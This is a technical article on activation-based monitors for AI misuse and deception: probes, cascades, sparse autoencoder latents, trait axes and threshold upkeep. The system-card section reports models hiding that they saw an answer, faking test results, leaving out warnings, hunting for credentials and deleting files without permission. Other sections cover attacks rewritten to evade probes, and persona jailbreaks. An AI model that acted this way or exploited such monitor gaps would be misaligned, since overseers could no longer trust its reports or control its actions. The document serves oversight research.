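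Averaging fails because it dilutes a short attack. If 100 tokens of an attack score 5 and the other 899,900 tokens score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but this helped only a little on long prompts.

Taking the highest token score has the opposite problem. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold and tokens are independent, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of a false alarm. This may be why the 20-head MultiMax probe, which adds up the maximums of 20 learned scores, caught every long attack but flagged most harmless long prompts.

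The rolling attention probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then takes the highest one. A single odd token has less influence than under a plain maximum, and a short attack still fills several windows. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for further tests. Probes found with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, performed about as well. Training directly on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

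Long inputs, like long conversations, would cause more false positives at both ends of a signed score. A team that uses the maximum score to detect deception and the minimum to detect honesty should therefore check the false positive rate at each end separately for short and long responses.

The rolling probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to evade detection. All these figures come from test sets, so they don't measure the probes' recall on live traffic. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one of each kind that did best on validation data.

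### A loss that trains mainly the high end

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic tested on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike the Gemini probes, it monitors the model's answer as well as the user's request, and it can stop the answer partway through. It scores each token with a linear probe that reads every layer.

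Each training exchange has only one label, harmful or harmless, even though a harmful exchange may begin innocently. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give such openings a score near 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by smoothing the scores over 16 tokens and then weighting each token's error by

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ),

where z_t is the smoothed score and τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. With τ = 1, as in their experiments, a token with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of a token with a score of −3 in the same exchange.

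The probe can give the innocent opening of a harmful exchange a low score without much penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same token weights heavily penalize a confident false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues considered weighting tokens by the score's absolute value, but this would have penalized confident low scores before any harm appeared.

This is a sensible way to train a detector for one behavior, but it makes low scores poor evidence of the opposite behavior. Once a token's score is well below the others, training does little to separate −3 from −6. A team that wants evidence of honesty from the same architecture would need a second probe, with honest responses as its positive class and its own weighted loss.

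### Sending some cases to a language model

Probes take little enough computation to run on all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that once the main model has computed its activations, a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

Both companies use a cascade, which combines a cheap probe with a more expensive language model. Google DeepMind's is the two-threshold system described earlier. One such cascade had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending 8% of inputs to Flash also gave a lower error than either classifier alone. The error bars are wide, so the cost saving is more certain than the accuracy gain.

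Kramár and colleagues find the two thresholds by starting with the language model judging every input. They then calculate how much error the probe would add if it took over the k lowest-scoring inputs and called them harmless, L(k), or the k highest-scoring inputs and called them attacks, R(k). For a cascade that hands over k_L inputs at the low end and k_R at the high end, the total added error is

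L(k_L) + R(k_R).

The two choices do not interfere as long as the two groups do not overlap, so at each step the team can hand the probe inputs from whichever end adds less error per language-model call saved. The added error can be negative, because the probe is sometimes right when the language model is wrong.

The method suits a score that separates "attack" from "not an attack", because the cases in the middle are uncertain. It would work badly for a signed score between deception and honesty if most traffic were neutral, because recipes and routine coding answers would fall in the middle and the language model would have to check nearly everything.

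Anthropic's cascade avoids this by forwarding only exchanges with high scores. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran it as a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without acting on it. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe forwarded about 5,500 to a second classifier. The system then combined the two scores, weighting the probe's by 0.55 and the classifier's by 0.45, and would have refused about 50 exchanges. It would have allowed more than 99% of the exchanges the probe forwarded.

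The cascade needed about an eighth as much computation as an earlier cascade without a probe. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat it, testers found one serious vulnerability. The refusal rate of 0.05% is some of the best available evidence on false alarms in production, because the rate of mistaken refusals can be no higher than that. It does not measure recall, because nobody labelled the harmful exchanges that the probe let through.

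McKenzie and colleagues tested a cascade for detecting high-stakes conversations. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with synthetic examples from GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts and conversations in which a model uses tools. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using about a millionth of the compute.

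Large language models did better than probes at a strict threshold, with the best language model catching 55% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate and the best probe catching 43%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter, with a looser threshold and a second check. For the stronger monitors, a cascade usually gave equal accuracy with a half to a third of the compute.

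Their probe also measures only high stakes in practice, since "low-stakes" means only that little is at risk. To build the test sets, the researchers had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, removed those rated 4 to 7, and balanced the remaining high- and low-stakes examples. The AUROC therefore measures performance on fairly clear cases, while live traffic would include many less clear ones.

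The cascade's rule for choosing uncertain cases also depends on this balance, because it sends the examples with scores closest to the median to the language model. When half the examples are high-stakes, the median lies near the boundary between the classes. If only 1% of live traffic were high-stakes and the probe scored all of it above the low-stakes traffic, the 10% of examples nearest the median would all be low-stakes. A team using this cascade on real traffic should instead choose the uncertain range from scores on labelled examples.

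### Probes and SAE classifiers

A classifier can use SAE latents instead of the whole activation, and the latents' labels may make its decisions easier to interpret. Anthropic tested this idea in 2024. Anthropic's later production monitor uses a linear probe on ordinary activations. The simplest of Google DeepMind's misuse probes are also linear and use ordinary activations.

McKenzie and colleagues also chose ordinary probes, citing reliability problems with SAEs in earlier work that included *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). In that study, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE latents helped on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage over standard methods, even when labels were scarce or noisy.

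Standard probes are hard to outperform when training and test examples come from the same source. On 12 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' collection, Kramár and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.944 for logistic regression and about 0.975 for an attention probe. But an attention probe missed 88% of the long cyberattack prompts, so performance on data similar to the training set is a poor guide to performance on data that differs from it.

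In 2025, Google DeepMind compared SAE latents with ordinary linear probes for detecting harmful intent. The linear probes did very well on both familiar prompts and prompts unlike the training data. Classifiers using around 20 SAE latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Single latents could not fit even the training data well. This is direct evidence against using one latent as the only detector for harmful requests, although a different SAE or a narrower target might give better results.

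### Trait axes with a label at each end

Persona vectors, like the personality vectors described earlier, give a signed score for a model's character. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that Anthropic introduced the method in 2025 and that it needs only a written description of a trait. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment among the method's uses.

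Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, put such axes in front of users. Their chat interface displays six traits of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a label for positive scores and another for negative ones. One axis runs from sycophantic to honest and another from toxic to respectful. If v is the difference in means and a is the activation at the last token of the user's message, the score is

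s = (a · v) / ‖v‖².

The interface computes this score before the model replies and then rescales it. A score of −0.3 on the empathy axis appears as 0.3 for "unempathetic" and 0 for "empathetic", so the display can never show nonzero scores for both ends of an axis at once.

To test the axes, Karny and colleagues had Claude write system prompts that asked for each trait at levels from 1 to 10. The relationship between these levels and the scores was close to linear, with an R² of at least 0.90 for every trait. This is evidence that the axes work when a model follows instructions about the trait. However, the test did not include ordinary conversations in which the trait never came up, and the researchers set the scale with prompts designed to maximize or minimize each trait. A score near zero therefore does not necessarily mean a response is neutral.

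They also simulated conversations with user messages designed to push the score toward one end or the other. These are the average changes for a chatbot with an ordinary assistant prompt:

| Axis | Messages aimed at the first end | Messages aimed at the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic to honest | +0.06 | −0.23 |
| Toxic to respectful | +0.24 | −0.28 |
| Empathetic to unempathetic | +0.66 | −0.12 |
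| Romantic to platonic | +0.37 | −0.01 |

All the changes have the expected sign, but some axes barely move in one direction. The messages for the two ends may have differed in strength, or the chatbot may already have been close to one end, as an ordinary assistant is already platonic. Either way, a change of 0.1 is unusual toward some ends and routine toward others, so using one alert threshold for both ends of an axis would be a poor choice.

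Karny and colleagues then had 246 people rate a chatbot's traits after talking to it. Those who saw the display gave ratings closer to the chatbot's scores, and a display that changed after every message helped more than a fixed one. The study shows that people can use a signed display. However, it measured accuracy against the same scores that the display showed, so it provides little independent evidence that "honest" is the right label for negative sycophancy.

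The Assistant Axis, the main line of variation among a model's roles, also has a meaning at each end. The axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average across roles that the model fully adopts. *The Assistant Axis* reports that models stayed near the assistant end in simulated conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness.

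In another experiment, the model played a role in one turn and received a harmful request in the next. The first turn's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second turn (0.39 to 0.52). Harmful answers rarely followed responses near the assistant end. The rate varied more after responses at the far end, because "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the default assistant but differ greatly in how harmful they are. A low score is therefore a reason to look more closely, but not in itself evidence of harm.

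The paper's intervention acts on only one end. Activation capping replaces an activation h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is a unit vector along the axis and τ is a minimum value. If τ is 5 and the projection h·v is 2, capping raises it to 5. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. Capping several layers reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without a loss on tests of ability.

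A limit at the high end would do little, because the default assistant is already close to that extreme. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of a dataset that mixed default responses with role-play, which is roughly the default assistant's average. That threshold may suit an intervention that does little damage when it acts unnecessarily, but if used to trigger an alarm, it would flag about half of ordinary responses, assuming their scores were symmetric around that average. The experiments used simulated conversations and benchmarks, so the false alarm rate on live traffic is unknown.

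### Deception and concealment in system cards

Anthropic used several SAE latents to look for misbehavior while training Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's 2026 system card. An automated pipeline used contrasting examples to find latents for concepts such as deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) and distress. It flagged a training transcript if any latent's highest value in that transcript reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

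These are separate one-ended detectors, and a low value on a latent never counted as evidence of good behavior. Taking the maximum also picks up irrelevant text, so the pipeline used Claude to group the flagged transcripts, then removed groups in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups.

In one flagged transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched a file system for its grading criteria. In a separate investigation of internal coding sessions, an earlier version of the model accidentally saw the answer to a task during a search, then reported an unnecessarily wide confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. No worrying latents were active during the search, but latents for manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active when the model hid what it had seen. These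 examples suggest that latents can help reviewers find concealment. The card does not report the pipeline's recall or precision, and the transcripts the pipeline screened came from training.

The same investigation found that a latent's negative direction need not produce the opposite behavior. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Adding the direction of a latent for "unsafe and risky code" made the model refuse more often, and subtracting it made the model continue the task by ordinary means, so both changes reduced the search for credentials.

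The low end of a persona vector can still be informative. Vectors for traits like "cautious" and "perfectionist" had lower values before destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, than before otherwise similar harmless steps, while vectors for positive emotions had higher values. Adding the positive-emotion vectors made destructive actions more likely, and adding the vectors for careful traits made them less likely. The differences in value are averages, and the card does not test the vectors as alarms at a fixed false positive rate.

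Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports a method in which a second model translates an activation into a written description, and a Claude-based investigator looks for differences between these descriptions and the model's output. The method doesn't use an axis. Behavioral monitoring, which takes less compute, had already flagged the transcripts, so the activations were used to explain the flags.

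In one transcript, the model told a user that its new game strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it could not run code. Descriptions of its activations at that point indicated that it was making up the experiment. In other cases, the model left out a warning that its activations suggested it considered important. Such an answer may contain only true statements, so a monitor for falsehoods could miss it. A written description can note both that an answer is true and that a warning is missing, but it may also include made-up details, and it provides no score for setting a threshold. Anthropic took these activations from an early version of the model.

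### Running a monitor over time

A team that runs two detectors should log both scores for every response, including those that trigger no alarm. The scores take almost no storage, and the team can use them to change thresholds later or fit the joint model described earlier without reprocessing old traffic. A team that uses a signed score should log the highest and lowest token scores as well as the average, because strong positive and negative scores can cancel out in the average.

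Reviewers also need to see responses from the middle of the range, where both neutral and mixed cases fall on a signed score. Suppose 980,000 of 1,000,000 responses fall between the two thresholds, and reviewers read 300 of them at random and find no lies. By the same calculation as for control sets, the 95% upper limit on the share of lies is about 1%, so the middle could still contain about 9,800 lies. To rule out more than 100, reviewers would need to read about 29,000 responses without finding a lie. If the team has both scores, it can also review responses that score fairly high on both deception and honesty, where mixed cases are most likely. It should still keep the random sample, because the targeted one can't be used to estimate the share of lies in the middle as a whole.

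Reviewers should check whether the lowest-scoring responses are honest under pressure or merely unlike the deceptive training examples. If they find lies among them, the score may have reversed for that kind of response. The reviewed examples can then become training data. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding just 32 labelled examples from the target setting improved their probes, and that synthetic data still helped when they had 256 labelled examples.

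Model updates can make old thresholds wrong even if the direction still separates the classes. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), researchers fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base for different traits and measured how the average activation changed on 50 neutral prompts. The copies all moved partly the same way, and one shared direction accounted for about half the length of each change. If an update adds the same vector δ to every activation, a score along direction u changes by

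u · (x + δ) − u · x = u · δ.

The AUROC stays the same, but the false positive rates at the two ends move in opposite directions, as they do when traffic changes. Resetting the thresholds on a new control set corrects both rates.

Other changes require a new direction. The same study found that, once the shared direction was removed, traits with opposite effects on behavior were no more opposed in activation space than random pairs. A team therefore can't assume that an update will change its honesty and deception detectors in opposite ways. Anthropic also found that the causal effects of individual SAE latents often changed during Mythos Preview's later training, so a latent's label may need rechecking after an update.

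After each model update, a team should first run the old monitor on labelled examples and fresh control responses, using activations from the updated model. If only the false positive rates have changed, new thresholds may be enough. If the AUROC or the recall at the new thresholds has fallen at either end, the team should refit the detector for that end. Before the new version triggers alarms, the team can run it alongside the old one in a shadow deployment and review the responses on which they disagree.
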